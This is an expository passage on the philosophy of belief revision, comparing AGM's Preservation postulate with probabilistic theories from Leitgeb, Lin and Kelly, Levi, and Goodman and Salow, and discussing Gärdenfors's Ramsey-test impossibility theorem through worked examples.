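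But stability doesn't require this. Shear and Fitelson point out that her beliefs would also be stable if she left both red shapes open, as the Lockean does. To get AGM, Leitgeb adds a postulate about revision that has the same content as Vacuity and the two supplementary postulates combined. The resulting method resembles Grove's spheres. Of any two stable sets of open worlds, one contains the other, so Nora can use some of them as her spheres.

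Before Nora learns the color, the threshold must be above .8 and no higher than .9 to fit her beliefs. Afterward, if she still believes that the object is a circle, it can't be higher than 2/3. So under the added postulate, she obeys Preservation by lowering her standard for belief just when she gets evidence that the object isn't a circle. Leitgeb's theory permits this, but it gives a critic who thinks she should drop the belief no reason to change their mind.

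Goodman and Salow examine a stricter version with a fixed threshold, t. Anything with a probability of at least t must stay at or above t after any discovery compatible with it. They also assume that discoveries change the relative probabilities of the answers to Nora's question only by eliminating some answers. Preservation then always holds, but Inclusion can still fail.

Suppose three possible answers to a question have probabilities of .79, .19 and .02, and Nora can find out only whether the third is true. She leaves answers open, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold of .8, and she believes that the rest are false. At first she leaves the first two open, so she believes that the third is false. When she learns that it is false, the probability of the first answer rises to about .806. That reaches the threshold on its own, so she now believes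 the first answer. She has gained a belief by learning something she already believed, which AGM forbids.

Leitgeb can block the new belief by letting the agent raise her threshold for belief when the news arrives. Goodman and Salow reply that stability doesn't require her to raise it. Full AGM therefore requires an assumption about how the threshold changes, in addition to the stability of beliefs.

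### The coin again

Stability also rules out beliefs that seem reasonable. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The chance that this takes exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, and so is the chance that it takes more than n. If Nora believes that there will be at most n flips, she leaves open the possibility of exactly n, which is only as probable as everything she has ruled out. Stability requires it to be more probable, so she can't believe that there will be at most n flips for any n, even 700.

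Goodman and Salow cite an argument that the difficulty remains even if the coin is unfair. Suppose the coin favors heads, and Nora believes that there will be at most three flips. The first flip lands tails. If she keeps her belief, she expects at most two more flips. But she is in the same position as before the first flip, when she expected at most three. The only informative belief that avoids this conflict is that the first flip will land heads, because tails would contradict it. So she must either believe this or have no view about how many flips there will be.

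She can get her belief back by dividing the possibilities more coarsely. If she distinguishes only "at most seven flips" from "more than seven", their probabilities are about .992 and .008, and she may believe the first. What Nora may believe about the bag also depends on how she divides the possibilities. After seventeen red balls, "unbiased" has a probability of about .043. If she asks only whether the bag is biased, her belief that it is biased passes easily. If she also asks what color each of the next three balls will be, the least probable possibility with a red-biased bag is three black balls in a row. Its probability is about .061, which is still above .043, so the belief passes. If she asks about four balls, that figure drops to about .024, and she can no longer believe that the bag is biased, even though the bag and her evidence are the same.

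Leitgeb accepts that rational belief depends on context in this way, including on which possibilities a person is distinguishing. This isn't absurd, since people do seem to rely on a belief for one purpose and reopen the matter for another. But it doesn't help Preservation in the problem cases. Suppose Nora divides the possibilities coarsely, believes that there will be at most seven flips, and then sees six tails. She never ruled out six tails, but the probability of her belief has fallen to one half, so it is no longer more probable than not.

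Leitgeb can reply that the theory covers only news that can be expressed in terms of the possibilities Nora distinguishes. If she distinguishes only "at most seven flips" from "more than seven flips", she can't express the news that the first flip landed tails. To learn about individual flips, she must first adopt a finer division of the possibilities, and under that division she never believed that there would be at most seven flips. On this reply, she doesn't violate Preservation, because she loses the belief when she adopts the finer division, before she takes in the news.

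## Which weaker principles survive if Preservation fails?

In three theories, a person's beliefs can violate Preservation and still be consistent and closed under logical consequence. Each theory derives Nora's beliefs from her probabilities and lets her lose a belief when she learns something compatible with everything she believed. The theories differ over which of AGM's other requirements she must still meet.

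In all three, beliefs are relative to a question with exactly one true answer, such as whose umbrella this is. Nora rules out the answers that are too improbable, leaves the rest open, and believes whatever follows from her evidence and the claim that one of the open answers is true. When she gets new evidence, she conditionalizes and applies the same rule to her new probabilities. At least one answer always stays open, so her beliefs are consistent even in a lottery.

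### Three rules for ruling out answers

The letter t stands for a different number in each theory.

- Under the tracking theory, which Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, defend, Nora rules out an answer if some other answer is more than 1/t times as probable. So answer a stays open exactly when P(a) ≥ t × P(b) for every answer b.
- Under the theory that Isaac Levi published in 1967, she compares each answer with the average. If her evidence leaves n answers possible, their average probability is 1/n, and a stays open exactly when P(a) ≥ t/n. Here t measures her boldness, from just above 0 to 1.
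- Under what we can call the top-answers rule, which Goodman and Salow defend, she takes the most probable answer, then the next, and stops as soon as their total probability reaches t. If several answers tie, she takes all of them or none. So a stays open exactly when the answers more probable than a have a total probability below t.

Levi wanted beliefs to offer the best trade-off between being informative and being probable. On one reading of the formula, ruling out an answer gains Nora 1/n of the available information, which she values at t/n, but adds a risk of error equal to the answer's probability. She rules it out when that value exceeds the risk. The top-answers rule resembles a standard practice in Bayesian statistics of summarizing a distribution by its region of highest probability.

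Suppose somebody has left an umbrella in Nora's office. It belongs to Ravi with probability .52, to Sofia with .24, to Tom with .14 and to Uma with .10. The table lists the people Nora leaves open as possible owners, first on this evidence alone and then after each of two alternative discoveries.

| Theory | At first | If she learns it isn't Ravi's | If she learns it isn't Uma's |
|---|---|---|---|
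| Tracking, t = 1/4 | Ravi, Sofia, Tom | Sofia, Tom, Uma | Ravi, Sofia, Tom |
| Levi, t = 1/2 | Ravi, Sofia, Tom | Sofia, Tom, Uma | Ravi, Sofia |
| Top answers, t = .8 | Ravi, Sofia, Tom | Sofia, Tom, Uma | Ravi, Sofia |

At first, all three rules exclude only Uma. Ravi is 5.2 times as probable as Uma, but only 3.7 times as probable as Tom. Half the average probability is .125, which is more than Uma's and less than Tom's. Ravi's and Sofia's probabilities add up to .76, and adding Tom's brings the total to .90.

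If Nora learns that the umbrella isn't Ravi's, the probabilities for Sofia, Tom and Uma become about .50, .29 and .21. Sofia is only 2.4 times as probable as Uma, half the average is now .167, which is below Uma's .21, and Sofia and Tom together reach only .79. So Nora can no longer rule out Uma under any of the three rules. The news was compatible with her beliefs, so all three theories violate Preservation.

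Suppose she learns instead that it isn't Uma's, which she already believed. The probabilities for Ravi, Sofia and Tom become about .58, .27 and .16. Ravi is still 3.7 times as probable as Tom, so nothing changes under the tracking theory. But half the average is now .167, which is more than Tom's probability, and Ravi and Sofia together reach .84, so she also rules out Tom under Levi's theory and the top-answers rule.

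### Why the tracking theory uses odds

Lin and Kelly motivate their theory with two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows Nora car keys and a driver's license, so he probably owns a Ford. Havit does nothing, but it is slightly more likely that he owns a Ford than that neither of them does. The strongest thing Nora believes is that one of the two owns a Ford. Then she learns that Nogot was pretending. It is now almost as likely that neither friend owns a Ford as that Havit does, so it seems sensible for her to stop believing that one of them does.

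Lin and Kelly point out that if Havit does own a Ford, Nora's original belief was true and justified but wasn't knowledge, because it depended heavily on a falsehood about Nogot. They argue that any theory that can describe this kind of case must violate Preservation. A defender of Preservation could let Nora keep the belief and conclude that Havit owns a Ford, as Leitgeb's stability theory permits, but that conclusion would have a probability only just above one half.

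The theory is named after the condition that a method of revision tracks conditionalization. A method does this if Nora always ends up with the same beliefs whether she updates her probabilities and then works out what to believe, or works out what to believe first and then revises those beliefs directly. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, describes the tracking problem as finding a well-behaved rule for belief together with a method of revision that tracks conditionalization. Defining the revised beliefs as those that fit the new probabilities would satisfy the condition, but Lin and Kelly want a method that Nora can use without consulting her probabilities again.

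This is possible because news that only eliminates answers leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. Nora can therefore rank one answer above another whenever it is more than 1/t times as probable, and then forget the probabilities. In the umbrella case with t = 1/4, she has to remember only that Ravi ranks above Uma. When she learns that the umbrella isn't Ravi's, no remaining answer ranks above Uma, so she leaves Uma open. Three answers allow only nineteen such rankings, but infinitely many probability distributions. A fixed ranking couldn't reproduce the other two rules, under which news about Uma leads Nora to rule out Tom.

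Lin and Kelly also prove that no method can track conditionalization and satisfy both Inclusion and Preservation, if the question has at least three answers and the rule for belief meets four modest conditions:

- For each answer, there is some range of probabilities at which Nora believes it.
- There is some range at which she leaves more than one answer open.
- She never believes a contradiction.
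- If she believes an answer, she goes on believing it when its probability rises and the others fall in proportion.

They show that if she obeyed both Inclusion and Preservation, she would have to settle on a single answer at almost every probability distribution, which would violate the second condition. Under the tracking theory, she keeps Inclusion and gives up Preservation. Mierzewski studies a form of Leitgeb's theory in which she keeps Preservation and gives up Inclusion, because she always adopts the strongest belief that would stay probable after any compatible news. The top-answers rule violates both principles. Levi considered the odds rule in a 1996 book but rejected it because it lacked a justification from decision theory.

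### How confirming a belief can add another

Under AGM, Nora never gains a new belief by learning something she already believed. The umbrella case violates this rule, and so does the case of a coin that someone flips until it lands heads. With a threshold of .99, Nora believes that this will take at most seven flips. Suppose she leaves before the first flip, and someone later tells her only that the coin landed heads within seven flips.

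She already believed this, but now it is part of her evidence. Given that evidence, the chance that the coin landed heads within six flips is 126/127, or about .992. So under the top-answers rule, she now believes that it did.

Goodman and Salow think we should expect this from any theory that distinguishes evidence from inductive belief. Nora's belief about seven flips went beyond her evidence. When someone confirms it, her evidence becomes stronger and can support further conclusions.

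A good objection is that it seems strange for Nora to start believing something just when it becomes less probable. By learning that the coin took at most seven flips, she has come to believe the conditional "if it took at most seven flips, it took at most six". That conditional is false only if the coin took exactly seven flips, and the probability of that has risen slightly, from 1/128 to 1/127. Goodman and Salow reply that the probability of six or fewer flips has also risen, and that this entitles her to rule out a seventh.

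The reply explains how the rule works, but the result is still odd. Suppose Nora is about to hear whether the coin took more than seven flips. If the answer is no, she will rule out exactly seven by induction. If the answer is yes, she will rule it out by logic. She can foresee that she will rule it out either way, yet for now she leaves it open. Lin and Kelly consider this a defect because it prevents a person from reasoning by cases. They note that, given Success, the ability to reason by cases is equivalent to Inclusion, so any theory that gives up Inclusion has this problem, though the tracking theory does not. Goodman and Salow accept the odd result, but they describe their case against this part of AGM as more theoretical than their case against Preservation.

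### How compatible news can reverse a belief

AGM also forbids Nora to go from believing something to believing its negation when what she learns is compatible with her beliefs. This can fail with the deck that is either fair, with probability .9, or made up entirely of aces of spades. If Nora asks only whether the deck is fair, and her threshold for belief is .85, she initially believes that it is. Drawing an ace of spades is compatible with that belief, but it raises the probability that the deck is not fair to just over .85, so she then believes that it is not fair.

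1. Before the draw, the probability that the deck was fair *and* she would draw the ace of spades was .9/52, or about .017.
2. The probability of a trick deck, which guarantees that card, was .1.
3. Given the ace, the probability of a trick deck is .1/(.1 + .0173), or about .852.

This is above .85, so she now believes that the deck is a trick deck.

The ace has this effect because it eliminates 51 of the 52 ways for the deck to be fair and none of the ways for it to be a trick deck. Both answers to her question, "fair" and "trick", remain possible. But learning that the umbrella isn't Ravi's eliminates one answer and doesn't change the odds among the others. Such news is *eliminative*. It can include irrelevant details and still be eliminative. If Nora also learns where on the table a coin landed, the odds about the number of flips stay the same. Goodman and Salow call the assumption that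 all news is eliminative "orthogonality".

If the news is eliminative, none of the three theories allows a reversal on compatible news:

1. Take the most probable answer that Nora had left open and that the news doesn't eliminate. There is one, since the news is compatible with her beliefs.
2. In all three theories, the answers she leaves open are more probable than those she rules out. So before the news, this answer was at least as probable as every other answer that survives.
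3. The news doesn't change the odds among the survivors, so this answer is now the most probable of all.
4. Each theory always leaves the most probable answer open. So some answer was open both before and after the news.
5. If Nora believed q before, q is true in that answer. She therefore can't believe ¬q now.

A defender of this principle might therefore want Nora to ask a finer question, so that the ace is eliminative. If she asks which of the 52 cards she will draw as well as whether the deck is fair, there are 53 answers. The trick deck has a probability of .1, and the 52 answers with a fair deck have about .017 each. Since those 52 tie and she needs most of them to reach .85, she leaves everything open. She then has no belief to reverse, but she can't believe that the deck is fair, even though this has a probability of .9.

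The bag of red and black balls gives a reversal at any threshold below 1. Suppose Nora asks only whether the bag is red-biased, and her threshold is .95. After seventreen red balls, she believes that it is. If she then learns that the next twenty-eight balls were all black, the probability that the bag is unbiased is about .96, so she now believes that it is unbiased. Because her question was only about the bag's bias, she had no view about the colors of future balls, so even this long run was compatible with her beliefs.

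### How expected news can remove a belief

Under the top-answers rule, Nora can't lose a belief by learning something she already believed, as long as she keeps asking the same question. What she learns is true in every possibility she left open, so the open answers don't become less probable, while the answers she ruled out may become less probable in comparison. The open answers are therefore still the most probable, and their total probability still reaches t. She may now need fewer of them to reach t, but she doesn't need to add any.

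Levi's theory gives no such guarantee. Suppose the umbrella is Ravi's with probability .4, and Sofia's, Tom's and Uma's with probability .2 each. With four possible answers and a boldness of .9, Nora rules out any answer with a probability below .225, so she believes that the umbrella is Ravi's. Ravi and Sofia have only blue umbrellas, while a tenth of Tom's and of Uma's are blue. It's dark, but since Nora thinks that the umbrella is Ravi's, she believes that it's blue. She turns on the light and sees that it is. The probabilities are now about .63 for Ravi, .31 for Sofia and .03 for each of the others. There are still four possible answers, so the limit is still .225, and she can no longer rule out Sofia.

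Nora's reaction isn't absurd, since the umbrella is now more likely to be Sofia's than it was in the dark. But it is still exactly twice as likely to be Ravi's as Sofia's, and Sofia has become more probable only in comparison with the average.

Goodman and Salow offer a more general counterexample. Someone repeatedly tosses a hundred fair coins together until they all land heads at once. The chance of this on any one toss is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. It seems reasonable for Nora to believe that it won't happen soon but will happen within some enormous number of tosses, y. The first toss fails, as she expected. The chances are the same as before, so she again believes that it will happen within the next y tosses, which now means by toss y + 1. She has therefore lost her belief that it will happen by toss y, although she learned only something she already believed.

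The numbers are simpler for the decay of an atom. Suppose that atoms of some kind last a year on average, and Nora's threshold is .99. On Monday, the chance that a particular atom will decay within a day is about .003, and the chance that it will last more than five years is about .007. So she believes that it will survive the day and decay within five years. On Tuesday the atom is still there, as she expected, and its chance of lasting any further length of time is the same as it was on Monday. She now believes that it will decay within five years of Tuesday, which leaves open a day that she had ruled out on Monday.

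These cases depend on the question "How much longer will it take?", whose answers divide up the future differently on Tuesday than on Monday. A defender of the principle can insist on a question with fixed answers, but it is hard to choose one. If Nora asks on exactly which toss the coins will all land heads, the first toss is the most probable answer, so she can't rule it out and can't believe that a hundred coins won't all land heads on the next toss. If she instead divides the tosses into a few fixed periods, she can rule out the earliest periods and keep her belief about toss y after the first failure. But then the number of further tosses she allows for shrinks with each failure, although she learns nothing about the coins from the failures.

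### What each theory keeps

The table covers the five consequences of AGM. "Yes" means the principle always holds under the stated assumptions, and "no" means it can fail. Except where noted, Nora keeps asking the same question. The last row is for the Lockean thesis, under which she believes whatever is probable enough.

| Theory and assumptions | No loss on compatible news (Preservation) | No reversal on compatible news | No gain on expected news | No loss on expected news | No reversal on expected news |
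|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tracking, eliminative news | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tracking, any news | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Levi, eliminative news | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Levi, any news | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Top answers, eliminative news | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Top answers, any news | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Top answers, question changes with the evidence | no | no | no | no | yes, if t is above .5 |
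| Lockean thesis, t below 1 | no | no | no | no | yes, if t is above about .618 |

The tracking theory preserves beliefs best when the news is expected. Such news rules out no part of any answer Nora had left open, so the relative odds of those answers stay the same and they all remain open. The answers she had ruled out can only become less likely relative to these, so they stay ruled out. Her beliefs about the question therefore don't change, even if some answers are compatible with both the news and its negation.

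Only the principle in the last column holds in every case. When the question is fixed, this is because expected news rules out no part of the most probable answer. That answer remains the most probable, so Nora's beliefs still leave it open, and she can't come to believe the negation of anything she believed before.

If her question changes with the evidence, a different argument works for the top-answers rule. Her old beliefs, taken together, had a probability of at least t, and learning something that follows from them can't lower that probability. If she now believed the negation of one of them, her new beliefs together would also have a probability of at least t and would contradict the old ones. This is impossible if t is above .5, because two contradictory claims can't both have a probability above .5. Goodman and Salow state the result only for thresholds above about .618. The result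 requires that higher threshold under the Lockean thesis because a Lockean's beliefs may not be closed under conjunction.

### Improbable beliefs

Judged by this table alone, the tracking theory departs least from AGM. Its main weakness is that it doesn't require beliefs to be probable. Goodman and Salow give the example of a computer that has a .99999 probability of turning on and, if it does, will display a random ten-digit number. Nora asks exactly what she will see on the screen. Each number has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, while a blank screen has a probability of 10⁻⁵, 100,000 times as high. Unless t is tiny, she rules out every number and believes that the computer is broken.

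The bag example has the same problem. Suppose Nora is about to draw a hundred balls and asks whether the bag is biased and what the exact sequence of colors will be. The most probable single answer is a red-biased bag and a hundred red balls. With t = 1/4, she rules out every sequence from an unbiased bag and every sequence with more than three black balls from a biased one. So before drawing anything, she believes that the bag is red-biased and that at least 97 of the hundred balls will be red, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

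Lin and Kelly could reply with a more general version of their rule, which gives answers different weights, for instance because some are more informative than others. A small enough weight for "blank screen" would stop Nora from believing it. But someone would then have to justify the weight, and the theory would be somewhat less simple.

Levi's theory faces the same objection if Nora is bold enough. At t = 1, she rules out every answer whose probability is below average. The blank screen is more probable than average, which puts each ten-digit number very slightly below average, so she again believes that the computer is broken. Lower values of t are safer. She rules out fewer than n answers, each with a probability below t/n, so their total probability is below t, and anything she believes has a probability above 1 − t. At t = .05, for example, all her beliefs have a probability above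 .95. The tracking theory has no such guarantee at any fixed t, because adding enough equally probable alternatives can make the favored answer arbitrarily improbable.

A supporter of either theory could tell Nora to ask a coarser question, such as whether the computer will turn on. But news often isn't even a partial answer to a coarse question, and then neither theory rules out reversals. Ian Hacking raised such a case against Levi in 1967. There are 65 decks, of which 13 are fair and 52 are trick decks. Each trick deck consists of 52 copies of a single card, and the card is different for each deck. Nora picks a deck at random and asks what kind it is.

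1. "Fair" has a probability of .2, and each of the 52 kinds of trick deck has a probability of about .015. With t = .3, the tracking theory has her believe that the deck is fair, because that is thirteen times as probable as any other answer.
2. She draws a card, say the seven of clubs. Two answers remain, and a deck of sevens of clubs is now four times as probable as a fair deck.
3. Four is more than 1/.3, so she now believes that she has the trick deck.

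The same would happen with any card, so Nora believes that the deck is fair while knowing that she is about to believe the opposite. This can also happen under Levi's theory if her boldness is above about .82. It can't happen under the top-answers rule if t is above .5, because if every card would make "trick" more probable than "fair", then "trick" is already more probable.

### Choosing the question

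The top-answers rule never leads to beliefs with a probability below t, but what Nora believes depends heavily on her question. If she asks exactly what the computer screen will show, "blank" is the most probable answer and the ten-digit numbers all tie. She has to include "blank" and every number to reach her threshold, so she can't believe that the computer will turn on. If she asks only whether it will turn on, she believes that it will.

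The finest question would make all news eliminative, but it can leave Nora with only trivial beliefs. In an example from Goodman and Salow, someone will flip a fair coin a hundred times. Surely Nora may believe that it won't land heads more than ninety times, and she can if she asks how many heads there will be. Before the first flip, 49 heads and 51 heads are equally probable. If the first flip lands tails, 49 becomes more probable than 51, but neither is eliminated, so the news isn't eliminative. To make it eliminative, she would have to ask for the exact sequence of heads and tails. All sequences are equally probable, so she would then have no beliefs about the outcome beyond what logic guarantees.

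Goodman and Salow suggest that when we describe someone's beliefs, the relevant question is usually the one under discussion. This would explain why reversals are hard to find in ordinary life. Once somebody mentions the ace of spades, we start asking about the card as well as the deck, and relative to that finer question, Nora had already ruled out that card. But they leave a full account of what determines the relevant question for future work. Without one, a defender of AGM can suspect that some of the counterexamples depend on a convenient choice of question.

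Because their rule depends on a question, Goodman and Salow also face an objection they raised against Lin's ranking of the composers, that Nora would give up a belief whatever she learned. They show that their own rule can have this result. Nora knows that 101 people went on a hike, and that one of them dropped a walking pole with a bare handprint on it. Two of the hikers each wore only one glove, one on the right hand and the other on the left. The other 200 hands were bare, and each is equally likely to have made the print.

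Nora wants to know who dropped the pole. Each hiker without gloves has a probability of .01, and each of the two wearing one glove has a probability of .005. With a threshold of .95, she rules out those two. She then learns which hand made the print. If it was a left hand, a hundred hikers could have made it, all equally probable, including the one with a glove on the right hand. If it was a right hand, the hundred include the other gloved hiker instead. Either way, she rules out none of the hundred, so she no longer believes that somebody without a glove dropped the pole, even though the probability of this is still .99.

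This can't happen under the top-answers rule if the news is eliminative, so asking a finer question would prevent it, as it prevents the reversal in the ace example. But a finer question doesn't prevent every failure of Preservation. In the example where someone flips a coin until it lands heads, Nora already asks for the exact number of flips, so each tail is eliminative news, but she still loses a belief.

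## What happens when beliefs include conditionals and beliefs about oneself?

In AGM's language, "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false. So if Nora believes that Greta is out, she also has to believe "if Greta is in, the building is on fire". People usually mean something stronger by "if". They also have beliefs about their own opinions, such as "I have no idea whether Greta is in". When belief sets include either these stronger conditionals or beliefs about one's own opinions, Preservation leads to contradictions, even if nobody's evidence is borderline and the person can rank every possibility.

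### The Ramsey test

In a footnote written in 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that people who argue about whether q will happen if p does are adding p hypothetically to what they know, and then arguing about q. In 1968 Stalnaker turned this into a general test for accepting a conditional: add p to your beliefs, make whatever changes consistency requires, and see whether you now believe q. If we write > for this kind of "if", the Ramsey test is:

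p > q ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K\*p

In *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Lindström applies the Ramsey test to "if the butler did not do it, then the gardener did". A detective should accept this exactly when she would blame the gardener on learning that the butler was innocent. The test works less well for "if the butler hadn't done it, the gardener would have", because that conditional is about how the world would have been, not how her beliefs would change. She may be sure that one of the two is guilty without thinking that the gardener was ready to step in.

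Gärdenfors, who had come to belief change through this idea, treated such conditionals as ordinary members of a belief set, but they behave differently from other members even in contraction, which is supposed only to remove beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest believes that the man in the next room is totally deaf. If she gives up this belief, she gains support for a new conditional, that if she practices the trumpet in the middle of the night, she will keep him awake.

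The Ramsey test makes revision monotonic, which means that if one person holds every belief another holds, this is still true after both learn the same thing. In symbols, if K ⊆ H, then K\*p ⊆ H\*p.

1. Suppose that q ∈ K\*p. By the Ramsey test, p > q ∈ K.
2. H contains everything in K, so p > q ∈ H.
3. By the Ramsey test again, q ∈ H\*p.

AGM's revisions aren't monotonic. When Nora has just seen the light, she believes that Greta or Hugo is in, and if she learned that Hugo was out, she would conclude that Greta was in. Then the colleague mentions that Greta is out. Nora keeps all her beliefs about the office and adds that Greta is out and Hugo is in. But if she now learned that Hugo was out, she would no longer conclude that Greta was in. She would decide that somebody had left the light on.

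Someone who accepts "if Hugo is out, Greta is in" may stop accepting it after hearing something compatible with her beliefs. This seems sensible, but Preservation forbids it if the conditional was in K, her original belief set.

### Gärdenfors's theorem

In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test and Preservation conflict in every AGM theory whose belief sets include conditionals, except trivial theories in which nobody is ever undecided among three incompatible possibilities. Chandler's *Preservation, Commutativity and Modus Ponens* borrows a story from the philosopher Richard Bradley that illustrates the proof well. Nora has three urns, labeled A, B and C. She knows that exactly one contains a prize, but has no idea which.

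| What Nora learns | Urns she leaves open | Where she would look on learning that it isn't in A | Conditional she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's in A or B | A and B | B | if it isn't in A, it's in B |
| it's in A or C | A and C | C | if it isn't in A, it's in C |
| it's in A | A | B, C or both, depending on her plausibility order | at most one of these two |

The trouble arises because A implies both "A or B" and "A or C". If an agent who learns A believes everything she would have believed on learning either weaker claim, she has to accept both conditionals.

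For the proof, let A, B and C be the sentences that the prize is in the first, second and third urn, respectively. Any two of them are incompatible, and each is compatible with Nora's initial beliefs, K.

1. Since A is compatible with K, she believes K+A after learning A. Suppose she then learns "B or C". This contradicts K+A but is consistent in itself, so her new beliefs, (K+A)\*(B ∨ C), must be consistent. By Success, they include "B or C". So they can't include both ¬B and ¬C.
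2. Now suppose she had learned only "A or B". Her beliefs would be K+(A ∨ B). They would include ¬C, since C is incompatible with A and with B.
3. She would still leave B open, so "B or C" would be compatible with these beliefs. By Preservation, she would go on believing ¬C after learning "B or C". So ¬C ∈ (K+(A ∨ B))\*(B ∨ C).
4. "A or B" follows from A, so K+(A ∨ B) ⊆ K+A. Since revision is monotonic, ¬C ∈ (K+A)\*(B ∨ C).
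5. The same argument with "A or C" in place of "A or B" gives ¬B ∈ (K+A)\*(B ∨ C).
6. Her beliefs therefore include both ¬B and ¬C, which step 1 ruled out.

Step 3 is hard to fault. Nora keeps her belief that the prize isn't in C, which follows logically from what she has just learned. Someone who rejects Preservation because of the bag of balls can still accept this use of it, since her belief isn't an inductive one that her evidence only just supports.

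Step 4 is more doubtful because it treats conditionals like any other belief. It assumes that whatever Nora would believe on learning "A or B", including conditionals, she would also believe on learning A. Chandler reports that most authors blame this assumption. *Belief-Revision, the Ramsey Test, Monotonicity, and the So-Called Impossibility Results* (2008) instead denies that the theorem shows any incompatibility between the Ramsey test and AGM's basic postulates, and attributes the usual reading to a methodological error.

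### Giving up the test

Gärdenfors presented the result as a dilemma between the Ramsey test and Preservation. Rott rejected the test in 1986. Rejecting it leaves AGM unchanged but requires another account of when to accept a conditional. The Ramsey test is appealing because it uses only AGM's existing theory of revision.

Weakening the Ramsey test instead is difficult. Gärdenfors showed in 1987 that several weaker versions, including some of Rott's, lead to similar contradictions. In *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test*, Lindström and Rabinowicz (1992) explored both weakening Preservation while keeping the test and weakening the test while keeping Preservation. They found a weaker test that avoids Gärdenfors's later results, but according to Chandler it puts extremely strict conditions on beliefs about conditionals.

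Levi argues that dropping the test wouldn't solve the problem, because statements of possibility cause the same conflict. Before the colleague speaks, Nora accepts "it's possible that Greta is in". Then she learns that Greta is out, which is compatible with everything she believes about the office, and she has to replace that statement with "it isn't possible that Greta is in". If her belief set contained such statements, this change would violate Preservation without involving any conditional.

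### Keeping conditionals out of belief sets

Levi's own solution is to deny that these statements are beliefs. On his account, a belief set determines which possibilities a person takes seriously when she deliberates. "It's possible that Greta is in" expresses the fact that Nora's beliefs leave this open. It describes neither the office nor Nora, so it is neither true nor false. A conditional is also neither true nor false, but it expresses what she would take seriously after revising her beliefs by the "if" clause. We can list the conditionals Nora accepts, but the list is derived from her belief set, and Preservation applies only to the belief set.

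Levi has a reason beyond avoiding the contradiction for denying that statements like "it's possible that Greta is in" have truth values. Suppose that this statement were true or false, and that Nora believed it. On learning that Greta was out, she would have to replace it with its negation, which is false according to the beliefs she is revising. Someone who wants to avoid error shouldn't deliberately adopt a belief they judge false. But if the statement has no truth value, she isn't replacing a truth with an error.

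Levi's account has difficulty with conditionals inside other conditionals. Nora might naturally think, "If Greta is out, then if Hugo is out too, somebody left the light on." To apply the Ramsey test, we would revise her beliefs by "Greta is out" and check whether the result contained the inner conditional, but on Levi's account no belief set contains conditionals. Gärdenfors thought this a serious loss. Levi thinks the worry excessive, and gives separate rules for accepting some sentences of this form. *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (2010) makes a related proposal. It treats conditionals as having only an inferential role and constructs ranked models to determine which assumptions of Gärdenfors's theorem then fail.

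### Restricting Preservation to factual beliefs

A third option keeps both the Ramsey test and conditional beliefs, but applies Preservation only to factual beliefs, those without conditionals. When Nora learns that the prize is in A, she keeps her factual beliefs and reconsiders which conditionals to accept. Revision is still monotonic, but this is harmless because her beliefs after learning A no longer contain everything she would have believed after learning "A or B". For example, "if it isn't in A, it's in B" may be missing.

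Preservation isn't the only postulate that needs restricting. Chandler reports a 2009 argument by Etlin that uses Inclusion instead. Suppose "if it isn't in A, it's in B" and "if it isn't in A, it's in C" can't both be true.

1. Nora would accept "if it isn't in A, it's in B" on learning "A or B". If Inclusion covers conditionals, this conditional follows from K together with "A or B".
2. A implies "A or B". So the conditional also follows from K together with A, provided that a stronger premise never destroys a conclusion.
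3. By the same reasoning, "if it isn't in A, it's in C" follows from K together with A.
4. So K and A contradict each other, although A was supposed to be compatible with K.

This argument doesn't apply Preservation to conditionals. Anyone who chooses this solution must therefore restrict Inclusion as well, or adopt a logic of conditionals in which step 2 fails. That makes it hard to read Gärdenfors's theorem as evidence against Preservation in particular.

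Lindström argues that conditionals should be exempt because the words "if p then q" express different propositions depending on the beliefs of the person considering them. For example, someone who knows only that Bizet was French might say, "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French." Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian might say, "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian." Neither seems mistaken. Lindström's account allows both to be right, because the worlds that count as most similar to the actual one depend on the speaker's beliefs.

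The derivation of monotonicity then fails. If Nora accepts "if p then q" and later adds to her beliefs, she still believes the proposition that the sentence expressed for her before. But the Ramsey test now concerns the proposition it expresses given her new beliefs, which she may not believe. Lindström uses Grove's spheres to prove that Preservation for propositions and the Ramsey test can hold together in nontrivial models, even with conditionals inside conditionals. The result is an odd account of disagreement, because if Nora accepts a conditional and her colleague rejects it, they may be talking about different propositions.

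### How many conditionals does the restriction free?

Preservation still protects some conditionals indirectly, even if it is restricted to factual beliefs. Lindström imagines someone who accepts that the old oak tree will still stand if there is a storm tomorrow, and who then learns that termites have infested the tree. She may well drop the conditional, and Lindström supposes that she does so without losing any factual belief.

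That is possible if she expects calm weather, because her beliefs about tomorrow stay the same and only her view of what a storm would do changes. If she instead leaves open that there will be a storm, both before and after she hears about the termites, then under AGM she accepts the conditional exactly when she believes "either there will be no storm or the oak will stand". This is a factual belief, so Preservation requires her to keep it, and therefore to keep the conditional too. If she ought to drop the conditional anyway, the oak is another counterexample to ordinary Preservation. In general, under the restriction, she can drop a conditional on compatible news only if its "if" clause contradicts what she believes after the news.

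Bradley proposed a narrower exemption in 2007, under which a conditional may be given up after compatible news only if the news *itself* contradicts its "if" clause. This covers the urn example, since "it's in A" contradicts "it isn't in A", but not the oak example, because termites don't rule out a storm. A person who expects calm weather and learns of the termites would still have to believe that the tree could survive a storm.

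Bradley's argument for the exemption concerned the order of discoveries. If Nora learns "A or B" and then A, Preservation for conditionals requires her to keep "if it isn't in A, it's in B". If she instead learns "A or C" first, it requires her to keep "if it isn't in A, it's in C". Bradley assumed that both routes must lead to the same beliefs as learning A alone, so she would have to accept both conditionals. AGM guarantees that the order of compatible discoveries makes no difference to factual beliefs, but Chandler doubts that this guarantee should extend to conditionals. If Nora first found evidence for "A or B" and only later for A, she can reasonably think that if the later evidence is misleading, the prize is in B.

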